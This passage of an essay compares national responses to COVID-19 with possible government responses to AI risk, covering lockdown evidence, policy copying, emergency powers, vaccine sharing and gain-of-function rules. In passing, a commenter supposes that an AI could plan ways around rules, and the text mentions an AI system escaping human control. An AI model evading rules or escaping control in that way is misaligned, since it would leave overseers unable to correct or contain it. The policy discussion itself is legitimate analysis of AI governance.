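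Boyd and colleagues also compared five places that openly tried to eliminate the virus (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) with everywhere else. The five averaged slightly fewer deaths than normal, and the rest had 167 excess deaths per 100,000. However, governments were more likely to attempt elimination if they thought they could achieve it, and the study period ends a year before China's surge.

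The studies disagree about the role of state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Bollyky and colleagues found no link between government effectiveness and infections or fatality rates. Ledesma and colleagues used death estimates from the same institute and found that government effectiveness was one of the best predictors of age-adjusted excess mortality, with a correlation of −0.60. Effective governments may have prevented deaths in ways that infection estimates miss, or the answer may depend on which adjustments the researchers make.

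### Copying the neighbours

Rich countries took very similar measures in March 2020, although their results varied enormously. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* that almost 80% of OECD countries adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks. They did so despite great differences in their hospitals, populations and outbreaks.

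The researchers followed 36 countries day by day from their first case and tested what predicted when each would act. The number of countries in the same region that had already adopted a measure was a good predictor, while the number of deaths in the country was a poor one. Each additional adopter raised a country's chance of adopting the measure on any given day by about 32%, so five of them roughly quadrupled it (1.32⁵ ≈ 4). More democratic countries acted more slowly on their own but were more sensitive to what their neighbours did.

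People also travel between neighbouring countries, so some of this similarity may come from outbreaks that arrived at the same time. The researchers adjusted for reported deaths and cases, but in March 2020 those counts were a poor measure of how far the virus had spread. Copying is still a likely explanation. A minister who doesn't know whether a school closure will work takes less political risk by doing what a neighbouring country has done, because nobody can accuse the government of falling behind.

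Governments that copy each other this way follow nearby examples more than good ones. Taiwan had shown by February that early checks and quarantine could contain the virus, but most European governments did little until Italy locked down, and then they locked down too.

### What comparisons between countries cannot show

Copying also weakens statistical comparisons between countries, because a study of 177 countries has far fewer than 177 independent cases if many governments copied others' decisions.

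Luck matters too. When cases double every three days, a country that the virus reaches two weeks later has a great advantage, and no index of trust or preparedness measures that. Some of the outcomes are also model estimates. IHME had to estimate infections in many countries from deaths, hospital admissions and other national characteristics, so a correlation with those estimates can partly reflect the modellers' assumptions.

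Most importantly, a correlation between countries doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed. Bollyky and colleagues say their study was not designed to find causes. Trusting countries had fewer infections, but that doesn't mean a government could prevent infections by raising trust, or that the trusting people within a country were the careful ones. It is also unclear what caused the large share of variation that the study left unexplained. It could be good and bad decisions, which another government could learn from, or chance and bad data.

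### Were good responses within reach?

In 2022, commenters on one of Paul Christiano's posts about AI risk debated what this variation means for AI. One was fairly hopeful, arguing that although the early American response was terrible, Taiwan's was quite competent, and Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland also mostly acted sensibly at the start. The commenter estimated that a good early response was one to two standard deviations better than a typical one. On a bell curve, only the best 2% to 16% of governments would respond that well, or about 4 to 31 of the 193 countries in Boyd and colleagues' study. Good responses would then be uncommon but well within human ability.

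The same commenter thought advice could change how a government responds. Politicians in a new crisis panic, look for something to do, and mostly copy other governments, but they may do something sensible instead if someone who understands the problem is advising them at that moment. The commenter thought a good adviser whom the American president listened to could usually get at least a moderately sane response.

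A critic replied that this depends on why some countries responded well. If Taiwan succeeded because of its experience with SARS, its success is little evidence of how countries would handle AI, since none has been through a comparable AI disaster. The critic also thought COVID was the easier problem. People have long experience of disease, masks and closed borders were cheap and effective compared with anything available against AI, and a virus cannot plan ways around the rules as an AI might. If most governments failed at an easier problem, the few that succeeded give little reason for hope.

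The hopeful commenter answered that COVID was not so easy to understand. Many policymakers were still confused about exponential growth a year into the pandemic. Governments may also take AI more seriously than COVID because AI could threaten the state. COVID killed citizens but left states intact, and some states became more powerful.

Taiwan's vice-president in early 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during the SARS outbreak. He was the well-placed expert that the hopeful side has in mind, but he also had the experience that the critic says will be missing, so Taiwan's case doesn't settle the dispute. Britain offers some evidence that expert advice can help or harm. Its advisers' doubts that the public would comply may have contributed to the delay, and a week before the lockdown, modellers at Imperial College London published a widely read report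 on what the virus could do without strict measures.

Czechia's record weakens the hopeful case. It acted early in 2020, but by the end of 2022 it had more excess deaths per person than the United States. Another commenter similarly argued that Australia's government had kept up severe restrictions regardless of the harm they caused, and that its early success was partly luck because the same policy would have been a mistake against a milder virus. The hopeful side replied that its claim was only about early responses. But a danger that builds over years requires good decisions for years, and the early months of COVID are weak evidence that governments can keep making them.

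The critic's argument also has a gap, because New Zealand had no SARS experience to draw on and still did better than almost any other country. Being a remote island helped, but its government still had to lock down before anyone had died, which few others did. The hopeful side is therefore right that an ordinary democracy can respond well to a new danger, but it has not shown that the countries that matter most for AI are likely to do so.

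### When one competent country is enough

The value of a few good responses depends on the danger. If each government independently has a 16% chance of responding well, the more generous figure above, the chance that at least one of ten governments does so is 83% (1 − 0.84¹⁰). The chance that two particular governments both respond well is under 3%, and the chance that all ten do is about one in 90 million.

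One success is enough when other countries can use the result. After one laboratory published the coronavirus genome, scientists everywhere could make tests, and a vaccine works just as well in countries whose governments failed to prepare in February 2020. A cheap and reliable method for making AI systems safe would be similar if other developers were willing to use it. A competent government can also protect its own people from a danger it can keep outside its borders, as New Zealand did.

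A country cannot protect itself through its own policies alone from a weakest-link problem, in which a failure anywhere harms people everywhere. New Zealand's COVID-19 response would have helped it much less if it had been unable to close its border. If a company in one country could release an AI system that nobody could contain, careful rules in the other 192 countries would not protect them. Their safety would depend on the governments of the few countries able to build such a system.

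Governments do not decide fully independently, though. They copy each other, which makes it more likely that many countries get the answer right together, and also that they all get it wrong. A good early example from a closely watched country could therefore have more influence than the calculation suggests, especially in democracies, which were the most sensitive to their neighbours in 2020. But copying a lockdown protected the country that did it, whereas a government that copies another's limits on AI may give up an advantage to a rival that doesn't.

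## Was the strong response the right one?

Copying a neighbour's lockdown made sense only if lockdowns worked, and many critics think they barely did. If the critics are right, the COVID response is a warning against emergency action, and its lesson for AI is nearly the opposite of the one Krakovna draws.

The best-known statement of this case is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton.

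### The case against the lockdowns

Macedo and Lee begin with the pre-2020 pandemic plans. Lee told Princeton SPIA (2025), the university's school of public affairs, that the planners acknowledged distancing measures might not work and warned that they would do enormous harm to society. Macedo, quoted by Penn LDI, a health economics institute, says WHO stressed in its 2019 plan the uncertainty about every measure, from masks to school closures.

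The book argues that experts and officials then dropped these doubts within weeks and took China as their model. It blames a "laptop class" of people who could work from home and so felt little of the harm from the restrictions, which fell on poorer workers and children. It also says these people discouraged dissent. Its main example is the Great Barrington Declaration of autumn 2020, in which hundreds of scientists proposed lifting most restrictions, protecting the vulnerable, and letting immunity build up among everyone else. Francis Collins, the head of the US National Institutes of Health, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, tried to quell the debate it started.

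The book finds no evidence that the measures reduced mortality, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025). It weighs this uncertain benefit against public debt, inflation, unemployment, failed businesses, lost schooling and worse mental health.

British documents support the complaint that governments neglected the costs. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, note that a July 2020 government report on the harms of lockdown did not quantify any effect beyond five years. They also quote advisers who, on 22 March 2020, wanted to make complacent people feel more threatened "using hard hitting emotional messaging". Many of those people were young and had correctly judged that their own risk was low.

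### What the book's critics say

*Reflections and Revisionism* (Parmet, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. Wendy Parmet is a public health lawyer who helped write a March 2020 open letter that the book criticises, so she has a stake in the argument. She concedes that experts made mistakes, that policymakers often undervalued the interests of schoolchildren, and that Collins and Fauci's attempt to shut down debate was troubling.

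But she thinks the book misreads the earlier doubts. She and her colleagues had mainly objected to quarantines and travel bans that singled out particular groups, such as immigrants, not to rules that applied to everybody. The book acknowledges that President George W. Bush's administration had planned to use distancing measures in a pandemic. WHO had also recommended closing schools and workplaces in an extraordinarily severe flu pandemic, although on very weak evidence. The old plans therefore left room for such measures despite doubts about them, and weak evidence that the measures work does not show that they fail.

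Parmet also thinks the book blames the wrong people. Governors decided how strict the rules were, and 26 of the 50 were Republicans. By the summer of 2020, most governors had already moved closer to the position of the Great Barrington Declaration than to that of its opponents. Many states reopened bars and restaurants before schools, over the objections of many public health experts. The declaration never explained how to shield the vulnerable in a country where an estimated 176 million people had at least one condition that put them at high risk.

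On mortality, she objects that the authors' comparison of strict and lenient states ignores infections that crossed state lines and does not seem to account for how well people obeyed the rules. She cites a 2024 study by the economist Christopher Ruhm that associated state restrictions with fewer deaths, and a systematic review from the same year that concluded lockdowns helped but had notable unwanted effects.

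### Three million lives or a few thousand

The most famous estimate in favour of lockdowns comes from Flaxman, Ghani and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They estimated that lockdowns and other measures had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020, and that lockdowns alone had cut transmission by 81%. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state used the paper in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

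Their model works backwards from each day's deaths to the infections that caused them. A first version from March 2020, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, explicitly assumes that transmission changes immediately when a government acts, rather than through gradual changes in people's behaviour. Any caution that people adopted on their own therefore counts as an effect of the policy.

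The 11 countries have about 374 million people, so 3.1 million deaths would have been about 830 per 100,000 in roughly three months. Bulgaria, which had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates in the world, took three years to reach 1,070. The estimate is right only if Europeans would have carried on as normal while more than one in every 120 people around them died.

Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, also criticized the model for holding R constant after a lockdown begins, when it should dip and then recover. At first most infected people are at home and soon run out of relatives to infect, so R falls sharply. But key workers still infect one another at work, and they make up a growing share of new cases, which raises the average R again. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood let R change smoothly instead of in steps, and the model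 no longer contradicted his finding that British infections were falling before the lockdown.

Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University were more favorable, calling the estimates credible in the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. The finding that R fell below 1 in all 11 countries is much more reliable than the number of lives saved, because it doesn't depend on estimating what would have happened in Europe without lockdowns.

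At the other extreme, *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024) estimates that the lockdowns of spring 2020 reduced COVID deaths by 3.2% on average, preventing about 6,000 deaths in Europe and 4,000 in the United States by the end of June. The three economists searched through 19,646 studies and found 22 from which they could calculate a comparable effect on deaths. Their headline figure comes from eight of these, which used an Oxford University index of how strict each government's rules were.

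The 3.2% average is less reliable than it looks. The eight estimates range from 35% fewer deaths to 12% more. The economists gave more weight to studies that reported smaller margins of error, so three quarters of the weight falls on three studies, which found reductions of 0.3%, 2.4% and 4.0%. Leaving out the one study that found more deaths raises the average to 4.8%, and a simple average of all eight gives 8.9%. The first version, *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns* (2022), put the figure at 0.2%. All these numbers are small compared with Flaxman's, but after a sixteenfold revision, the exact figure deserves little confidence.

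The definition of a lockdown is also very broad, covering any policy with at least one compulsory measure, even if that is only a mask rule. But the 3.2% figure compares the average European or American lockdown with a policy of official advice alone.

Timing pulls the figure down too. Half of the people who died did so more than 23 days after infection, on the figures Wood and colleagues use. When Britain locked down on 23 March, many of those who would die by mid-April already had the virus, and no order could have saved them by preventing infection. Herby and colleagues deliberately excluded studies that looked only at well-timed lockdowns, because they wanted to know what the average one did. That is a fair question, but a small effect from lockdowns that often came late is poor evidence that an early one would have failed. (They doubt that timing mattered much, because places the virus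 reached early tended to do badly whenever they locked down.)

### Why the estimates disagree

Most of this disagreement comes from what each study assumes people would have done without orders. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town would die if nobody reacted, that fear and official advice reduce this to 100, and that a lockdown reduces it to 97. The response saved 903 people compared with no reaction, but the lockdown saved 3 compared with fear and advice alone.

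| Study | What it measures | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaxman and colleagues | Deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020 | No measures, and no change in behaviour without them | 3.1 million fewer |
| Herby and colleagues | Deaths in Europe by 30 June 2020 | Official advice without compulsion | About 6,000 fewer |

Orders and voluntary caution affect each other. Herby and colleagues mention a British survey taken just before and after Boris Johnson announced the lockdown, in which the announcement itself made people more worried. They accept that some compulsory measures may have been necessary to make people change their behaviour voluntarily. If so, their 3.2% estimate covers only what the stricter rules added, and the first, mildest rules may have had a much larger effect.

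Because governments copied one another, the effects of their measures are even harder to estimate. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022) point out in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality* that governments acted at nearly the same time in the first wave, which leaves researchers very little basis for comparing countries with and without a measure. Herby and colleagues, however, see an advantage in the copying. They argue that if a country locked down because its neighbour had, its own death toll did not drive the decision, which removes one source of bias.

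In August 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a review that seemed to contradict the economists. Its announcement, *Packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions with complementary effects unequivocally reduced COVID-19 infections* (2023), says that combinations of measures clearly reduced the spread of the virus. Hanke, Herby and Jonung (2023) attribute the difference mostly to training, since they are economists who study how people respond to incentives, while the Royal Society's team came mainly from medicine and public health. A simpler explanation is that the Royal Society looked at infections and the economists looked at deaths, and studies of infections include many that the economists had excluded.

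Wood and colleagues reconstructed infections from daily deaths in ten European countries and found that most waves had peaked before a full lockdown began, or without one. Governments order lockdowns while cases are rising, and cases always fall eventually, so a fall after a lockdown doesn't show that the lockdown was necessary. But Sweden and Switzerland, which avoided full lockdowns in some waves, had broader waves with several peaks. Lockdowns probably made epidemics shrink faster, even where infections were already falling for other reasons.

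This still leaves a wide range of possible benefits, but it rules out the strongest claims on both sides. Lockdowns did not save three million Europeans, a figure that assumes the public would otherwise have done nothing. It is also hard to believe that cutting contact so sharply did almost nothing to slow a disease that spreads by contact.

### Counting the costs

Wood and colleagues also try to estimate what the response cost per year of life saved. Early modelling predicted half a million British deaths with minimal precautions. Subtracting the deaths that happened leaves at most about 300,000 people saved, or 3 million years of life if each had another ten years to live. They put the cost in borrowing and lost output at £1 trillion, which is about £330,000 per year of life saved. The British health service usually refuses to pay more than £30,000 per year of life.

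The £1 trillion figure is the weak point because, as Wood and colleagues admit, some of the damage would have happened under any policy. Frightened people stop going to restaurants whether or not the law closes them. In the American phone data, stay-at-home orders explained only a small part of the fall in visits to businesses. If people would have stayed at home anyway, the orders both saved fewer lives and did less economic harm. Herby and colleagues are inconsistent because they attribute most of the caution to voluntary choices, then weigh the small remaining benefit against the "enormous economic costs associated with lockdowns".

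School closures are a stronger example for the critics, because parents cannot choose to send a child to a closed school. In a 2025 study that Parmet cites, Maciej Jakubowski, Tomasz Gajderowicz and Harry Patrinos used results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and found that maths scores had fallen by about seven months of learning, and by more where schools had closed for longer. Not all of this was due to closures, since scores also fell in Sweden, which kept most younger pupils in the classroom. Still, children bore much of the burden of protecting older people, although they faced little danger from the virus themselves.

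Economic damage can also shorten lives. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of English areas and the rest widened by seven to nine weeks per person. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals 9 to 12 million years of life across the UK, three or four times their upper limit for the years the COVID response saved. This would be a strong argument against the response if the pandemic had the same effect, but nobody has shown that it did. The 2008 figure also includes the effects of the spending policies that followed the crisis, which a different government might have avoided.

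### Did emergency powers last?

At least 99 governments declared a state of emergency during the pandemic, according to Herby and colleagues. They cite the economist Robert Higgs, who described a "ratchet effect" in which each emergency leaves government agencies permanently larger. If this applied to the pandemic, governments would keep emergency powers after the danger had passed.

Some emergency measures outlasted the lockdowns. The American national emergency began in March 2020 and lasted until April 2023. But it did end, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, after the two years Parliament had set. China abruptly dropped Zero COVID after nearly three years.

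The US Supreme Court also pushed back. It ended a federal halt to evictions in 2021, and in 2022 it blocked a rule that would have made large employers require either vaccination or masks and testing. Jay Bhattacharya, a leader of the Great Barrington Declaration, now runs the National Institutes of Health. The response to COVID seems to have left American public health officials weaker, which is roughly the opposite of a ratchet, where emergency powers outlast the emergency.

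A few well-known democracies are too small a sample to show what happened to emergency powers under 99 governments, and such powers are more likely to last where courts are weak. An agency may also keep its staff, budget and habits after the legal emergency ends. But COVID did not prove that emergency powers persist.

### The overreaction argument applied to AI

In September 2026, when warnings about AI were getting heavy news coverage, several commentators compared them to COVID. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues for relying mainly on existing law, with changes where necessary. He thinks comprehensive new regulation and industry self-regulation both wrongly treat AI as one thing, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026) is much cruder. It calls for "a pause on the AI panic" and suggests,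 without good evidence, that Democrats are using AI to win an election as they supposedly used the virus.

Some of these comparisons get COVID itself wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists among panics that came to nothing a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Its evidence is that COVID killed 7 million people in three years. But the warning was not far off. The 7 million figure covers only reported deaths, and WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in the first two years alone, even with lockdowns, voluntary caution and vaccines.

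The most serious version comes from Roger Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an essay for the Brownstone Institute, which opposed lockdowns. Bate accepts that AI may be dangerous. But he worries that anyone who wants to restrain it has to rely on governments and international bodies, and he thinks COVID showed that these exaggerate what they know, punish dissent and rarely admit mistakes. Emergency authority, he writes, "tends to persist and expand", so he thinks fear of AI could lead to permanent state control over computing, research and information. Private companies, in his view, have to worry about lawsuits, competitors and their reputations.

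Bate gives no data for his claim about emergency powers, and the examples from democracies mostly contradict it. The claim might still hold for AI. COVID powers ended partly because vaccines and falling deaths showed that the emergency was over. No daily count would show that the danger from AI had passed, so a government could always say it was too early to relax. Bate's trust in private companies is harder to defend, because lawsuits offer no remedy if a disaster leaves nobody to bring or defend them.

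### What cannot be undone

The best reply to all these critics is that waiting is low-risk only when people can undo the harm it causes. A government that locks down unnecessarily can reopen the shops a month later, but it cannot bring back people who died because it waited. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could correct the mistake. A good record so far is little comfort either. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026), a historian of pandemics, is unsure whether warnings of AI-designed viruses are overblown, but notes that the lack of a biological disaster so far does not mean there will never be one.

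This reply is right about the worst cases, but it understates the harm done by restrictions, some of which is also permanent. A ten-year-old who missed months of school may never fully catch up. Because of visiting bans, some people in care homes died alone, without seeing their families again. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases. If he is right, holding back AI could also lead to deaths.

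So the size of these losses matters as well as their permanence. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. Someone who takes that risk seriously will think this threshold very low. But a delay that merely let a less careful developer take the lead might not reduce the risk at all, and people would still die waiting for the cures.

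Bate's fear is harder to include in this calculation. A government that gained lasting control over the most powerful technology in the world might be impossible to remove, and that loss could also continue indefinitely. This risk is a good reason to be careful about which powers a government gets, how long it keeps them, and who can take them away. Britain's two-year limit on its COVID powers is a modest example of such care.

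Britain's government had to improvise its lockdown in a rush because it had wasted February instead of preparing, and the subtitle of Lind's essay, "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", fairly describes the result. People who fear a panicked crackdown on AI therefore have as much reason as anyone to want the rules drafted early, with expiry dates.

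## Did states cooperate during the pandemic and prevent the next one?

A government that drafts good rules early still cannot control what other governments do. In 2020 states had selfish reasons to help one another, because an outbreak anywhere could restart one at home. After the emergency, they had equally good reasons to make another pandemic less likely. People who worry about AI have paid most attention to what governments did in this later period, and one of them treated it as a test of whether a disaster would make governments act.

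### The alarm and the borders

WHO's emergency declaration of 30 January 2020 did not oblige any government to act. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that covers such emergencies, WHO can recommend measures but not require them. WHO advised against travel restrictions, but the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By the end of March, nine in ten people lived in a country that restricted arrivals, according to the Pew Research Center. The treaty requires governments that restrict travel against WHO's advice to send it their reasons within 48 hours, but many did not.

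Some of these governments, such as New Zealand's, were right to ignore the advice. But travel bans also give governments a reason to keep quiet about new variants. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant and quickly reported it, and dozens of governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses.

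### Masks and vaccines

In early March 2020 Germany banned the export of masks and France requisitioned its mask stocks. Italy, which had Europe's worst outbreak, had asked its EU partners for protective equipment, and on 10 March its ambassador to the EU complained that none had responded. By late April, a month after the G20 leaders had promised to work together, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or restricted exports, mostly of medical supplies, because of the pandemic.

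Each export ban looked sensible to the government that imposed it, since it would keep masks for the country's own nurses. Together, the bans made the shortage worse, because importers rushed to buy whatever they could still get and factories risked losing the foreign cloth or parts they depended on.

Inside the EU the bans lasted only weeks. In mid-March the European Commission introduced a common permit system for exports to the rest of the world, and in return members lifted their restrictions on one another. The Commission later bought vaccines for all 27 members and offered them doses in proportion to population. States that already shared strong institutions could resume cooperating after a bad start, although exports to neighbours such as Serbia now needed permits.

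COVAX was the main attempt to share vaccines worldwide. WHO set it up in 2020 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. The plan was for rich and poor countries to buy from one pool, with donors paying for the poorest. Each country would get enough for 20% of its people before any country got more.

The COVAX pool was also a form of insurance. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. If each candidate had a 20% chance of working, a country with a contract for one had a 20% chance of getting a working vaccine, while a pool with contracts for ten had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But a rich country could sign six contracts of its own and have a 74% chance without waiting its turn for the pool's doses. Many rich countries joined COVAX and also made their own deals.

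By mid-November 2020, buyers had reserved about 7.5 billion vaccine doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that 51% of these were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's population. These countries had reserved more than six times as many doses per person as the rest of the world.

COVAX planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it didn't deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. Its main early supplier was the Serum Institute of India, and the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021 as a huge wave of infections hit the country. Rich countries donated spare doses, but often too late to be useful. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million of them, mostly because the doses were about to expire.

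COVAX took until the end of 2023 to deliver nearly two billion doses. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if poorer countries had reached WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of their populations by the end of 2021.

### What states did share

Cooperation on science went much better. Within days of the genome's publication on 11 January 2020, WHO posted instructions for a test designed by a Berlin laboratory. Moderna injected its first trial volunteer 65 days after the genome was published, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December with a vaccine from a German and an American company. WHO's Solidarity trial tested possible treatments on patients in dozens of countries and showed that several popular drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, did little or nothing. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines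 prevented 14.4 million COVID deaths in their first year.

Laboratories could publish a genome and still use it themselves, but sharing became harder once it meant giving up an advantage. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID products. The World Trade Organization did not agree on even a limited version, for vaccines alone, until June 2022.

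The results suggest that states might readily share AI safety research when they give up little by doing so. The same results are poor evidence that states would share scarce computer chips, or hold back their own AI development while a rival went ahead.

### Soares's test

Some people who worry about AI have hoped that governments would take the problem seriously after a warning shot, a harmful event that shows a larger danger is real. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies AI risk, argued against this hope in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022).

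His test case was gain-of-function research, laboratory work that gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission. Supporters say it helps them anticipate how viruses will evolve, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape. In 2011, researchers caused an uproar by making a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, then resumed it in 2017 under a new review system.

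In early 2021 Soares urged members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He argued that banning dangerous gain-of-function research should have been easy, because governments often fund it themselves and the main force behind it was "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". The public had also just been through a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. Restraining AI would be far harder, because it has enormous amounts of money behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

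Soares wrote that by October 2022 advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". Governments still funded the dangerous research and spent little on better vaccines. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI warning shot has to explain why the voices of reason will be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

The argument doesn't require COVID to have come from a laboratory, since any pandemic shows what an escaped virus could do. But politicians may not make that connection. In a reply to Soares, Fabian Schimpf pointed out that most officials believed the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, so they didn't see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Another commenter, Roko, thought that strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin would lead to significant action.

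Rob Bensinger, defending Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccines, which protect people wherever a virus comes from. He added that it is a much smaller step from a possible leak to a real one than from an early AI accident to a superintelligence that nobody can control, so a government that cannot take the first step is unlikely to take the second. Another participant expected people to explain away an AI accident by deciding that the company's chief executive was evil and that the accident meant nothing for AI in general.

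### Was it a fair test?

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that COVID is only one example. Governments are large and inconsistent, and may do well on a hard problem after failing at an easier one. Another commenter gave the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an example of success on a harder problem, since far more governments have wanted a bomb than have wanted to alter viruses. Kokotajlo still put the chance that governments would behave sanely on AI at only about 10%.

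Another participant recalled a researcher's finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". This explains why governments have managed some other bans, but it supports Soares more than his critics, because hardly anyone wanted gain-of-function research and governments had still not banned it.

It is also unclear how hard anyone had tried to get a ban. The post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* supports pursuing one as a trial run, partly because a clumsy attempt to regulate AI itself could turn the industry hostile or make AI a party-political issue. But the post also reports a vague memory that leading biosecurity specialists were not focusing on a ban, because they thought there were easier ways to make progress. If so, Soares was judging a campaign that had barely begun. One reply to Soares compared the effort to the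 campaign for more housing in California, which had little influence when it started and won major laws about ten years later.

Policy campaigners outside effective altruism often expect a significant reform to take six to ten years. By that standard, Soares reached his conclusion early, after less than two. Some people also had more success than he did. One British participant concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. Britain published a new biological security strategy in June 2023, backed by £1.5 billion a year, though this does not show how much credit the advocates deserve.

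Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, disagreed with Soares's focus on governments. They had hoped that a warning shot would change AI companies more. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10%, the chance that it would shift resources to safety at about 80%, and the chance that this would be enough at about 70%. The chance of all three happening is therefore less than 6%. One reader doubted the 80% estimate and offered to bet against it.

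Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought a warning shot was much more likely but would be much less useful. He gave a 75% chance of at least one, a 50% chance that safety advocates would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get it carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then prevent a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 0.66%, or one in 150, which he considered high for a single way of reducing the danger.

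One later commenter rejected the test altogether, arguing that a ban on gain-of-function research would be a mistake and that governments deserve credit for not passing one in a panic. Soares assumes that the right policy is obvious, but many microbiologists would disagree. The lack of a ban in 2022 is therefore evidence of incompetence only to someone who already thinks the research isn't worth the risk.

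### Money for the next pandemic

Preparedness funding is a better test in this respect, because hardly anyone argues that governments should be less ready. In spring 2021 President Biden proposed about $30 billion to protect the United States against future pandemics. Congress reduced the amount during negotiations, and the resulting law, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, included none of it. Supporters had enough contacts in government to get the money proposed, but there was little public pressure to protect it when Congress looked for cuts.

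The Independent Panel expected COVID to cost $10 trillion. If another pandemic cost as much, a one-in-300 chance of preventing it would be worth spending $30 billion on.

Congress approved smaller sums, and other governments helped set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to pay for preparation in poorer countries. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in outside money, but the fund started with about $2 billion in total. In August 2025, the US health department began to wind down 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had made so quickly.

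The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks preparation should not depend on unusually wise politicians. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026) he recommends measures that need little ongoing attention, such as testing sewage for new viruses, developing a library of vaccines in advance, and planning trials before an outbreak begins. He thinks AI makes preparation more urgent because it can guide someone through laboratory work much as it guides people through repairing a washing machine. AI can also speed up the search for vaccines, but somebody still has to make and distribute them.

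### The American ban

The first step toward the ban that Soares had given up on came in May 2024, when the Biden administration announced stricter reviews of risky pathogen research. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the rules would have taken effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for them.

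On 5 May, the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It called for agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", stop funding such work in China and other countries of concern, and replace the Biden rules within 120 days. Trump justified the order with the theory that COVID had leaked from a laboratory, which Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* calls unsupported.

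The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for research that aims to produce, produces, or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen deadlier, helping it spread or escape vaccines, letting it infect new species, and recreating an extinct pathogen. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called this the first explicit prohibition.

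| Type of research | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Federally funded, meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function | Banned |
| Federally funded, might produce one of the seven outcomes | Allowed if an independent federal body finds that it doesn't meet the definition |
| Federally funded, in a country of concern or with a listed foreign institution or person | Banned |
| Privately funded, at an institution that takes federal life-science money | Allowed, but the institution must report it every year |
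| Privately funded, at an institution without federal money | Allowed; the government encourages voluntary oversight |
| Design of pathogens purely on a computer | Allowed unless it involves a listed country, institution or person |

Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The review body may also check up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the rules.

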